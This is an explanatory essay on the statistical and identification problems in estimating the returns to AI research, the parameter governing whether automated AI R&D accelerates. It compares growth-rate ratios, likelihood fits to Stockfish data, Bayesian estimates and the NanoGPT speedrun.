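# Estimating the returns to AI research: identification and statistical problems

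## The feedback parameter and the data behind it

Studies of the returns to AI research estimate how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Software here means the algorithms, training methods, data and code behind an AI system, not the chips that run it. Its efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the compute (the quantity of calculation) that a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If developers learn to train an equally good model with half the compute, A has doubled. Research effort, written I, is whatever goes into finding such improvements, whether people, money, experiments or a mixture.

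The feedback parameter, r, is a single number that economists call the returns to research. It matters more than it used to because AI systems now do part of the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the AI company Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. If AI comes to supply most of the research effort, better software will increase that effort, which will in turn improve the software. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down will depend partly on r. The published central estimates collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) range from 0.8 to 4, which is wide enough to allow either outcome.

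### The law of motion

Nearly all of these estimates rest on one equation from growth economics, which the economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, introduced to explain the growth of whole economies:

(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of efficiency. A value of 0.69 per year means that efficiency doubles every year. On the right, θ is a scale constant whose value depends on the units of A and I.

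The duplication exponent λ is the percentage by which the current rate of progress rises when research effort rises by one per cent. Doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ = 0.5, because researchers working in parallel repeat or hinder each other's work.

The fishing-out exponent β describes how progress slows as the easier ideas run out. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already taken: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Developers can make each of these discoveries only once. When β is positive, the same research team achieves a lower growth rate when efficiency is already higher.

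In some papers, the equation gives the absolute gain dA/dt instead of the growth rate. Multiplying both sides by A gives dA/dt = θ A^φ I^λ, where φ = 1 − β. The two forms describe the same model, but switching between them can mislead a reader. For example, when β = 0.5, φ is also 0.5. If past ideas have raised efficiency fourfold and effort stays the same, the absolute gain per year doubles but the growth rate halves.

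Jones modified an earlier model by the economist Paul Romer, which corresponds to β = 0 and λ = 1. In Romer's model, a constant number of researchers produces constant growth, and a larger number produces permanently faster growth. Jones argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this prediction. If β is positive, growth keeps slowing when the number of researchers is constant, and only a growing number can sustain the growth rate.

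### What different values of r mean

The returns to research are the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. This is easiest to see in balanced growth, where efficiency and effort each grow at a constant rate. The growth rate on the left of the equation is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too, which means A^β rises in proportion to I^λ. When effort doubles, I^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ, so A must rise by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which is r doublings.

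| r | Efficiency after effort doubles | Efficiency after effort rises eightfold | Rise in effort needed to double efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 2.8 times as high | 4-fold |
| 1 | 2 times as high | 8 times as high | 2-fold |
| 2 | 4 times as high | 64 times as high | 1.4-fold |

These figures describe steady growth, not the immediate effect of a laboratory doubling its staff. A sudden, permanent doubling first multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. The pace then falls back as the larger team works through the easier ideas sooner, and in the long run efficiency ends up 2^r times as high as it would otherwise have been. Some papers use cumulative research effort instead of current effort. In balanced growth the choice makes no difference, because the running total of an exponentially growing quantity grows at the same rate as the quantity itself.

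When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of effort then produces r further doublings of efficiency, which raise effort again in the same proportion, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

Replacing I with a multiple of A in the law of motion turns the right-hand side into a constant times A^(λ−β). This rises with A exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when r is greater than 1. When r is below 1, efficiency still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

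The ratio determines the direction of the change but not its size. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, then r = 2 and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 41%. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is still 2, but each doubling raises the growth rate by only 19%. Forecasting how fast growth would accelerate therefore requires both exponents, or r and one of them.

The threshold at 1 also holds only if there are no other obstacles. Chan and colleagues name several besides diminishing returns: research needs compute for experiments and data for training, some tasks may resist automation, and training runs can take three months or more regardless of the researchers' ability. If these are set aside and r stays at central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, they calculate that full automation would raise the pace of AI progress tenfold within about a year and a half. Tadepalli adds that if research tasks depend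 on one another, the share of them that AI can perform must also grow fast enough, or the remaining human work will limit overall progress. In his model, an r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a lasting software-driven acceleration.

### The series for efficiency

An estimator needs histories of both A and I over the same years. A is harder to measure because nobody observes it directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives about the simplest example available, using GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700. That is roughly nine and a half doublings of A, though on a task that has not been interesting for years.

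For newer models, analysts usually infer efficiency, A, as a residual. They take an index of capability, C, and an estimate of training compute, T, and assume that C = A × T. They then divide C by T to get A. Economists calculate total factor productivity (TFP) in much the same way, as the part of economic output that measured labour and capital do not explain. Any error in the capability index, the compute estimate or the assumed formula ends up in A.

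The choice of output data can greatly change an estimate of r. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of estimation methods, compares two calculations of Chinese TFP. One used official output figures and found growth of 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004. The other started from a higher estimate of output in 1978 and found growth of around zero. Combined with the same data on research effort, the first would imply a clearly positive r and the second an r close to zero.

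The estimate of r also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Suppose one analyst tracks A and another tracks its square. The second series doubles twice whenever the first doubles once, so the second analyst reports an r twice as large from the same events. For a forecast of automated research, the right scale is the one on which a doubling of measured progress doubles the supply of research effort, but we can't tell from a benchmark alone whether its scale has this property. Erdil and colleagues suggest a rule for choosing between a series, its logarithm and its exponential: use the version that one would expect to grow exponentially, eventually, if research inputs grew exponentially. In their study of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, they converted the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, so that a gain of about 99 points counted as one doubling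 of efficiency.

### The series for research effort

Effort looks easier to count, and in a narrow sense it is. The common choices are headcounts, the number of people publishing on a subject, and spending. Erdil and colleagues used three kinds of measure across the six fields they studied:

- For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the number of distinct authors of papers on the subject. In computer vision, that meant papers that a publication database tagged with both "computer vision" and "deep learning".
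- For Stockfish, the number of tests per day on the platform where volunteers try out changes to the program.
- For the United States economy, spending on intellectual property divided by the earnings of university-educated men, which converts dollars into a rough number of researchers.

Each measure is a proxy for the effort that raised A, and the choice of measure affects the estimate of r. For a chess program, one could count the people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. Narrow counts of a young field tend to grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a smaller base, and a faster-growing I gives a lower r for the same progress. Once a field is large, extra spending partly bids up salaries, so doubling the budget buys less than double the research.

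There is even less data on the leading AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but these include salespeople and lawyers and do not separate researchers from engineers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what the companies spend on running AI systems as research workers.

In principle, the data could be used to determine which measure of effort is right, since the correct one should explain progress best. Erdil and colleagues say that before anyone relies on an input series, the data should at least reject λ = 0, the hypothesis that the effort it measures has no influence on progress. They report that in practice the available series often fail this test.

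### Too little data and the wrong kind of data

An estimate of r can go wrong for two different reasons, and more data of the same sort cures only one of them.

The first problem is statistical. The law of motion has three unknowns, θ, β and λ, and each interval between two readings of A supplies one equation. Erdil and colleagues point out that estimating the unknowns therefore requires readings of A on at least four dates and a record of the effort in between. That is the minimum without noise, and allowing for even simple random variation in progress adds another unknown. A short or noisy series leaves a wide margin of error. If the errors are independent, quadrupling the number of observations roughly halves that margin.

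An identification problem remains however long the series grows. If efficiency and effort both double every year, values of λ = 1 and β = 1 fit the history perfectly, and so do λ = 0.3 and β = 0.3. Even a century of daily readings would not help to choose between these pairs, because both predict the same path. But if effort suddenly rose tenfold, the first pair implies that progress would at once become ten times as fast, and the second that it would only double. The analyst needs data from a period when this steady pattern broke, such as a year in which effort stalled or jumped while efficiency carried on from where it was.

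In that example both versions give r = 1, so r is unaffected, but other identification problems do affect it. Funders put money into research that already looks promising, so causation may also run from expected progress to effort. A long and precise series would then give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Economists usually address this with an instrument, a variable that changes research effort and affects progress only through that effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for one in their chess study but found none they could use.

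A published confidence interval covers statistical error under the model's assumptions, but normally not the chance that research effort was responding to progress or that a third factor was driving both. The estimate can therefore be badly wrong even when the interval is narrow.

### The rival approaches

Researchers estimate r from past data in three ways. The simplest is to divide the average growth rate of efficiency by the average growth rate of effort, which requires only those two averages and is exact in balanced growth. The second is to fit the law of motion, with an explicit model of the noise, to every observation in the series. This uses more of the available information but has much stricter data requirements. The third is to use economists' estimates for older fields, such as agriculture and semiconductors, instead of AI's short history. Those fields have decades of records,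 but their technology is different.

A fourth view is that estimating the parameter requires experiments, because none of these kinds of past data are adequate. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute (the computing power used to test ideas) each research team gets, and then measure each team's progress. Randomising would keep funding from depending on how promising the research is. They concede that this would be expensive. As a much cheaper substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

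## The case for dividing growth rates

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, by the growth rate of research effort, g_I. If efficiency grows at a rate of 0.3 a year and effort at 0.2, the ratio estimate is 1.5. These are continuous growth rates, or natural logarithms of the yearly multiple, so something that triples every year grows at ln 3, or about 1.1. Erdil and colleagues call dividing growth rates the naive method and recommend it only for rough calculations. Several figures that people quote for AI are nevertheless based on it, and there is a reasonable case for using it.

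### Deriving the ratio

The law of motion sets the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, equal to θ A^(−β) I^λ. Taking logarithms gives

log g_A = log θ + λ log I − β log A

The next step is to differentiate with respect to time. The constant θ drops out, log I changes at the rate g_I, and log A changes at the rate g_A, which leaves

d log g_A/dt = λ g_I − β g_A

The left-hand side is the proportional rate at which progress is speeding up or slowing down. Growing effort raises it by λ g_I, and the exhaustion of easy ideas lowers it by β g_A. In balanced growth the left-hand side is zero, so λ g_I = β g_A and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_I.

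### What speaks for it

An average growth rate depends only on the first and last values of a series, so the ratio needs very little data. The ratio also doesn't require separate values of λ and β, which cannot be estimated from a history of steady growth. Some measurement errors also cancel. For example, a headcount that always misses half of the researchers has the same growth rate as a complete one.

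The analyst also does not have to choose a model of the noise. Erdil and colleagues compare two noise models whose formulas differ in a single term, and report that switching between them substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r.

Perhaps the best argument for dividing growth rates is that the assumptions are easy to see. A critic can dispute g_A, g_I or the assumption of balanced growth and work out the consequences with a quick calculation.

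In four fields of software, Erdil and colleagues calculated the ratio and also made a Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with prior assumptions about the parameters:

| Field | Ratio estimate | Bayesian estimate (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 4.17 | 3.54 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 |

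The two columns agree very closely for computer vision and fairly closely for reinforcement learning, but they are not independent, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. In each field the researchers had only one average growth rate for efficiency, and they chose their prior assumptions so that steady exponential growth would be the typical outcome, with the ratio estimate as the baseline.

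### Who relies on it

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), an early formal model of how fast AI might advance, is one work that uses the method, according to Erdil and colleagues. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson and Daniel Eth express the method in terms of doubling times, dividing the time research effort takes to double by the time efficiency takes to double. They warn that the result is rough and sensitive to noise. For computer vision they prefer the Bayesian estimate, and they use the ratio only for computer algorithms in general.

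For those algorithms, Forethought uses a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on problems with large datasets. To measure effort, Eth and Davidson use US data from 1970 to 2014, when employment in programming rose about 12-fold, bachelor's degrees in computer science 25-fold and master's degrees 20-fold. They summarise all three as growth of about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of around 4, which they advise readers to take with "an especially large grain of salt".

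With continuous growth rates, r is 4.4 using programming jobs and 3.4 using bachelor's degrees. The choice of algorithm affects r far more than the choice between these two measures. Close to half of the algorithm families in the underlying data hardly improved at all, and for those the same calculation gives an r near zero.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the ratio to AI itself. They set g_A to ln 3 a year, based on *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. They also set g_I to ln 3, which gives r = 1, the threshold between acceleration and slowdown. They then use this value of r in a larger calculation of whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration.

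### Combining people and computers into one measure of effort

Research effort at an AI company has several components, and these grow at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues count three: human researchers, experimental compute, and the compute that runs AI systems as research workers, which they call inference compute. They combine the growth rates into a weighted average:

g_I = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

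Here S_L, S_E and S_K are the shares of research spending that go to people, experimental compute and inference compute, and the g terms are the growth rates of the quantities bought.

The correct weight for each input would be its elasticity, which is the percentage by which total research effort rises when that input alone rises by one per cent. Nobody observes elasticities directly, and spending shares can substitute for them only if laboratories minimise their costs.

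Suppose a laboratory spends 60% of its research budget on compute and 40% on staff. If the last dollar spent on chips produced more research than the last dollar spent on salaries, the laboratory could get the same research for less money by buying more chips and hiring fewer people. A cost-minimising laboratory has already made every such switch, so the last dollar spent on either input produces the same amount of research. Raising compute by 1% then costs 0.6% of the budget and raises research effort by 0.6%, in line with compute's 60% share of spending. The calculation also assumes that doubling every input doubles measured effort. This is only a convention about units, because λ captures any gain or loss from doing research on a larger scale.

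AI companies may not meet the cost-minimising condition. A company that cannot get all the chips it wants at the going price will spend less on compute than compute's contribution would justify, so the index will give compute too little weight. If compute is also growing faster than staff, the index understates g_I and the ratio overstates r. Cunningham and colleagues reply that spending shares would still be informative, since they reflect what the company believes each input is worth.

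Another way to calculate g_I is to take the growth of total research spending and subtract the average rise in input prices, weighted by the same spending shares. No ready-made price index suits AI research, where the price of compute falls quickly and wages do not.

Cunningham and colleagues don't know the spending shares either, but they don't need them to get their answer of ln 3. They assume that staff and experimental compute both triple every year, and the average of two equal growth rates is the same under any weights. In their sources, company staff grows two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold. If staff only doubled, r would be between 0.9 and 1.6 depending on the weights, and about 1.07 if a third of spending went to staff.

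Inference compute could change the result much more. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Even if total research compute stayed flat, that is a continuous growth rate of about 9 a year. With a 5% weight on inference compute, g_I would rise from 1.1 to 1.5 and the ratio would fall to 0.73. They leave this growth out because they think inference probably still takes a small share of spending, and because their efficiency figure dates from 2024, before the surge.

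### Away from balanced growth

When growth is not balanced, the derivative d log g_A/dt is not zero. Rearranging the equation for it gives the exact size of the error:

g_A/g_I = r − (d log g_A/dt)/(β g_I)

If progress is slowing, the derivative is negative and the ratio overstates r. If progress is accelerating, the ratio understates it.

The error from dividing growth rates can be large. Suppose λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, so the true r is 0.8, and that effort is growing at 0.2 a year and efficiency at 0.5. The ratio estimate is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, more than three times the true value. The estimate is too high because efficiency growth is slowing. Growing effort raises the growth rate of efficiency by a proportional 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 a year, but the exhaustion of ideas lowers it by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it falls at a proportional rate of 0.17 a year. Dividing 0.17 by β g_I = 0.1 gives 1.7, which is the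 gap between 2.5 and 0.8.

If effort keeps growing at the same rate, the law of motion implies the following path:

| Years later | Growth rate of efficiency | Ratio estimate | True r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Averaging over a longer period helps only partly. An analyst with data for the whole first decade would still estimate an r of about 1.6 and conclude that automated research would speed up, when in this example it would slow down. The numbers are plausible because they closely resemble those Erdil and colleagues found for the chess program Stockfish, where the ratio was 2.4 and the fitted value about 0.8.

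Once the growth rate is near its long-run level, the remaining gap shrinks at a rate of λ g_I a year. In the example this rate is 0.08, so the gap takes almost nine years to halve. The ratio is more reliable when λ is large or effort is growing fast. Erdil and colleagues prove that when effort rises continuously, the ratio of average growth rates approaches the true r as λ becomes very large.

For analysts who know λ, they also offer a correction that replaces current effort with the running total of I^λ. When λ is 1, this is cumulative effort, the measure Forethought uses to define r. The corrected ratio works without balanced growth, but only if the records begin when A^β was far below its later level, which is hard to check without knowing β.

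### Has AI been close to balanced growth?

Balanced growth requires only that inputs grow at a constant rate, so that rate can be high. Fast growth even helps, because it closes the gap sooner. If effort tripled every year and λ were 0.4, the gap would halve in about 1.6 years instead of nine, and a few years of steady growth would make the ratio fairly accurate.

The ratio can misestimate r when the growth rate of effort changes. Under the law of motion, a sudden rise in g_I lowers the ratio at once, because efficiency takes time to catch up, even though r has not changed. The surge in AI coding at OpenAI is such a change, so the figure of 0.73 above may reflect the timing of the surge more than the returns to research.

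Defenders of the ratio reply that the derivation requires a constant g_A, and that measured progress has been fairly steady. Cunningham and colleagues describe the historical rate of algorithmic progress as smooth and steady enough to make balanced growth "a reasonable benchmark". They do not expect that steadiness to last if AI begins to accelerate its own development, and they leave measuring r outside balanced growth to future work.

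This is a fair defence for the years before 2024, but there is little evidence that growth was steady. The tripling of efficiency is an average over 2012 to 2023, which can't show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. Cunningham and colleagues divide it by staff figures for 2022 to 2025. The mismatch in years wouldn't matter in balanced growth, but otherwise dividing one decade's average by the growth of inputs in a later boom could give almost any answer.

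Progress may also have accelerated since late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Cunningham and colleagues list later estimates of efficiency growth of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, compared with the earlier threefold. But the later estimates cover the whole process of building a model, while the earlier one covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from text. The increase could therefore reflect faster progress, the broader definition or both. Using the tenfold figure with the same growth in effort would raise the ratio from 1 to 2.1.

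If progress accelerated, even a correctly measured ratio would underestimate r. Suppose the ratio is 1, effort is tripling every year, and the growth rate of efficiency is itself rising at a rate of 0.2 a year. The true r is then about 1.4 if β is 0.5, and about 1.7 if β is 0.25. With a good record of progress, an analyst could tell which way the ratio errs, but would need a value for β to work out by how much, and the ratio method does not supply one.

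## The case for fitting a model to the whole series

Dividing growth rates ignores all the data between the first and last observations, including any slowdown that would reveal β. Erdil and colleagues argue that an analyst with a long record should use all of it. They fit the law of motion to every observation, include the irregularity of progress in the model, and report an error bar with the estimate. Their preferred estimate of r for the chess program Stockfish is 0.825, just below the threshold at which automated research would accelerate.

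### From the law of motion to a likelihood

The law of motion describes progress at an instant, but readings of efficiency come days or years apart. The first step is therefore to integrate the law over the interval between two readings, at times t₁ and t₂:

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ ∫ I(t)^λ dt

The integral on the right is the total research done during the interval, after allowing for duplicated work. The left side measures progress on a scale where a given amount of research always produces the same gain. If β = 0.5, that scale is the square root of efficiency. Raising efficiency from 1 to 4 raises the square root from 1 to 2, and raising efficiency from 4 to 9 raises the square root from 2 to 3. Both steps take the same amount of research, although the first multiplies efficiency by 4 and the second by only 2.25.

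Dividing the equation for one interval by the equation for another removes θ. Solving for β and λ takes two such divisions, which require three intervals and therefore at least four readings.

Real progress is irregular, so the model also needs a random component. Erdil and colleagues replace the steady accumulation of progress with a Lévy process, in which each stretch of research brings an average gain plus a random departure from it, and the departures in separate stretches are independent. The best-known Lévy process is Brownian motion, which changes continuously. Its changes follow the normal distribution, so very large ones almost never happen, but other Lévy processes can include sudden jumps.

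The model for Stockfish uses stable processes, restricted so that any jumps go upwards. The parameter α sets how heavy the tail of the distribution is. When α = 2 there are no jumps, and lower values make large jumps more common.

Each extra parameter requires another value of A, so a model with one parameter for the size of ordinary fluctuations and another for the frequency of jumps needs at least six values. With only six, the equations would have a solution, but no values would be left over for judging how far off it was.

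For any trial values of the parameters, the model gives a probability density for each reading, given the previous reading and the research done in between. The product of these densities is the likelihood, which measures how probable the whole observed history would be if the trial values were true. A computer then searches for the values that maximize the likelihood, which is called maximum likelihood estimation.

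The error bar comes from a technique called the bootstrap. The analyst generates many artificial datasets that resemble the original, refits the model to each, and measures how much the estimates vary. Erdil and colleagues used 100 such datasets for Stockfish.

A simpler option is linear regression. Taking logarithms of the law of motion makes the logarithm of the growth rate a weighted sum of log A and log I, and standard software can estimate the weights. But this fails whenever efficiency stays the same or falls between two readings, because zero and negative growth rates have no logarithm. Maximum likelihood has no such restriction, and it uses the data more efficiently if the noise model is right. Erdil and colleagues say that regression might be the better choice when there is serious doubt about the noise model.

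### Choosing how luck works

That proviso is serious because theory puts few constraints on the form of the noise. The two noise models compared earlier rest on different assumptions about how researchers' luck combines.

In one model, each unit of research has its own luck. If effort rises enough to quadruple the average rate of progress and the noise is normal, random variation only doubles, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. In the other model, all research done at the same moment shares the same luck, so the same rise in effort quadruples random variation too.

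Maximum likelihood gives more weight to less noisy observations. Under independent luck, progress in busy periods is relatively predictable, so those periods have more influence on the estimates. Under shared luck, busy periods are just as noisy in proportion to their progress as quiet ones. The two assumptions therefore lead to different estimates of λ, β and r unless the law of motion fits busy and quiet periods equally well.

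For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues chose a third version, adapted from a model of interest rates. It uses a clock that runs faster with more research effort and slower as efficiency rises and ideas run out. Average progress and luck both follow this clock, so a slow year has the same statistical pattern as a few fast months stretched over a longer time.

They consider this version theoretically natural, but say the final choice should depend on the data. If the noise model is wrong, maximum likelihood may converge on the wrong answer however many observations there are. The bootstrap would not reveal the mistake, because every refit uses the same noise model.

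### The Stockfish study

Stockfish suits the method because its developers measure it often. Erdil and colleagues had 255 values of its efficiency, starting in 2013. They convert Elo ratings to efficiency by counting a rise of ΔE points as a gain of exp(ΔE/142.987), based on the Stockfish project's own measurements of how much its rating improves when the program runs faster.

They measure effort by the number of tests per day, which counts experiments and so is closer to experimental compute than to the number of programmers.

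In 2020 the developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate board positions, and efficiency jumped. If the noise were normally distributed, a jump this large would be practically impossible, and fitting such a model to it could have distorted the exponents. The study therefore used a process with jumps, but simulations of the fitted model still rarely produce one as large.

| Parameter | Best fit | Standard error | What the best fit implies |
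|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 | Doubling the daily tests raises the current rate of progress by 31% |
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 | Doubling efficiency lowers the rate of progress by 28% |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 | Doubling the daily tests eventually raises efficiency by 77% |

The estimate of r is only about 1.2 standard errors below 1. If the true value were exactly 1 and the errors were roughly normal, an estimate this low would occur about one time in eight. The three researchers call the result weak evidence against a runaway acceleration, and only if AI research resembles work on chess engines (*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary from Epoch AI, the research institute where they worked).

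The much higher ratio estimate of about 2.4 comes from the same data, in which efficiency grew by 55% a year and tests by 23%. At the fitted r, 23% annual growth in tests could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, so Stockfish's rapid progress could not have continued unless testing grew much faster.

Erdil and colleagues tested whether Stockfish's rate of improvement depended on how many tests its volunteers ran. They fitted the model again with λ fixed at zero, which assumes no such effect, and compared its likelihood with that of the original fit. If effort had no influence, a gap at least as large as the one they found would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.004).

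They also cross-validated the two versions by fitting each to the first 80% of the observations and using it to predict the remaining 20%. The log-likelihood of the remaining observations was 2.79 nats higher under the version with effort, which means that they were about 16 times as probable under it. That ratio combines about 50 observations, so the average advantage on each was only about 6%.

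The test also depends on where the series is split. The researchers deliberately put the 2020 jump in the first portion. With an earlier split, both versions of the model estimated that jumps almost never happen, and the better score went to whichever happened to give them a slightly higher probability. The choice is reasonable, and the researchers disclosed it, but the comparison depends heavily on a single event.

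The Stockfish data allow separate estimates of λ and β because testing did not rise closely in step with efficiency. When Erdil and colleagues applied the same noise model to US productivity, the corresponding series moved together so closely that they could not separate the exponents. The Stockfish data still do not establish causation. Volunteers may have run more tests when the program looked promising, and the study has no instrument to rule this out. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that extra control variables or a different model could plausibly overturn the finding that effort matters.

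### Estimates from a single growth rate

Few fields have records like Stockfish's. For computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once), Erdil and colleagues had only one equation, from a single average growth rate, for four unknowns (θ, β, λ and the size of the noise). Countless combinations of values fit that equation, so maximum likelihood cannot produce a unique estimate. They instead used Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior distribution over the parameters and gives more weight to values that make the observed growth more probable.

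They gave λ and β identical, independent priors with a median of 1 and 90% of the probability between 0.08 and 12.7. Because r is the ratio of the two, its prior is even wider, with a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5. They also used a noise model with an exact formula for long intervals, because the approximation that works for Stockfish's closely spaced readings is unreliable over a decade or two.

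| Field and period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, before any data | – | 1 | 0.027 to 37.5 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

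The top of the prior interval is about 1,400 times the bottom. For computer vision, one observation reduces that ratio to about three. The reduction looks almost implausibly large for a single observation, but much of it comes from the law of motion.

The ratio estimate for computer vision implies that the number of authors grew at a continuous rate of about 0.64 a year. At that rate, efficiency in balanced growth would grow at 19 a year if r were 30 and at 0.02 a year if r were 0.03, compared with the observed rate of 0.92.

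Extreme values of r could match that figure only if growth had stayed far from its long-run level for the whole decade. Author numbers rose several hundredfold in that time, which would have given growth ample time to settle unless λ were very small. Most extreme values of r are therefore very improbable. In linear programming, author numbers grew only about fourfold in twenty years, so growth had less chance to settle and the interval is much wider.

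The individual exponents remain poorly determined because a growth rate mainly constrains their ratio. For computer vision, the 90% interval is 0.22 to 4.05 for β and 0.29 to 6.02 for λ.

Erdil and colleagues warn that their estimate of r depends heavily on their choice of the balanced growth rate as the typical starting rate. When observed progress is much slower than that rate, the calculation tends to give a lower r, which implies more strongly diminishing returns, even if the real reason is a different starting rate.

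The figure for SAT solvers shows how weak the underlying data can be. The study behind it said only that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware and assumed that software improved at the same pace. Effort in the field grew only about 8% a year, which explains much of the high r. Epoch AI describes none of the four results as statistically significant, although the 90% interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1.

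Epoch AI also notes that the data from these fields measure different kinds of efficiency. The computer vision data measure how much compute a system needs for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience it needs. The efficiency of running AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips determines the feedback loop, and neither set of data quite measures that.

A more basic limitation is that an analyst cannot test a model with a single growth rate, because a badly wrong law of motion would fit it as well as a correct one. The wrong model could still produce a narrow interval, and Erdil and colleagues say that the results have little value if the model is wrong. With hundreds of readings, an analyst can check whether the residual noise looks as assumed, or hold back some data and predict it.

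They still prefer the Bayesian estimate to the ratio because the ratio depends on the same law of motion and comes with no measure of uncertainty. This is a fair argument for reporting the intervals but a weaker one for reporting the medians, which the prior pulls towards the ratio.

### Language models and the NanoGPT speedrun

Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) extended the Bayesian method to language models. They measured effort by the number of papers on natural language processing and deep learning, and found a higher central estimate of r than those for computer vision and reinforcement learning, with a 90% interval entirely above 1. But they too had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they had to assume that progress was constant, and they consider the evidence for this weak.

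The result also depends on how effort is measured. As an alternative to paper counts, Ho and Whitfill used growth in compute spending and staff at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, with two-thirds of the weight on compute. On this measure, effort growth is about 1.15 a year and efficiency growth is 1.1, so the ratio estimate is 0.96. The interval based on paper counts doesn't include the uncertainty about how to measure effort, because its calculation assumes the paper counts are correct.

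Researchers have fitted models to data from AI companies, but not always to estimate r. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for compute in AI research. This parameter matters for automation, but it is different from r.

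The closest equivalent to Stockfish in language modelling is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Each record measures efficiency on a known date, so the output series is good, but the contest kept no comparable data on effort.

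*Expenditure Horizon* (2026), from METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, tried to reconstruct the hours of work behind each record. METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, and asked a language model to estimate the hours for every record from the code and the accompanying discussion. The resulting estimate was about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement since January 2025.

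The effort needed for a 1% gain hardly changed as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which surprised METR. If λ = 1, that effort should rise in proportion to A^β. It stayed flat while efficiency doubled, so 2^β is about 1 and β is about 0. Taken literally, this makes r = λ/β infinite, because progress would never become harder. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

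This calculation has no noise model and no error bar for β, and small errors in the trend of effort would change r greatly. If the true cost of a 1% gain had risen by 41% over that doubling, β would be 0.5 and r would be 2. If the cost had doubled, r would be 1. The effort data are probably too rough to rule out either case. On the six records that both sources covered, the language model's estimates agreed only weakly with the contributors' own and were about 37% too low in total. A constant undercount would not affect β, but one that grew with the difficulty of the work would hide the trend in effort that β measures.

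Including the earlier records would reverse the conclusion. METR roughly estimates that the first 14-fold speed-up cost about $50,000 in labour and the next 2.3-fold speed-up cost about $200,000. With λ = 1, the integrated law of motion matches those totals when β is about 1.9, which gives an r of only about 0.5.

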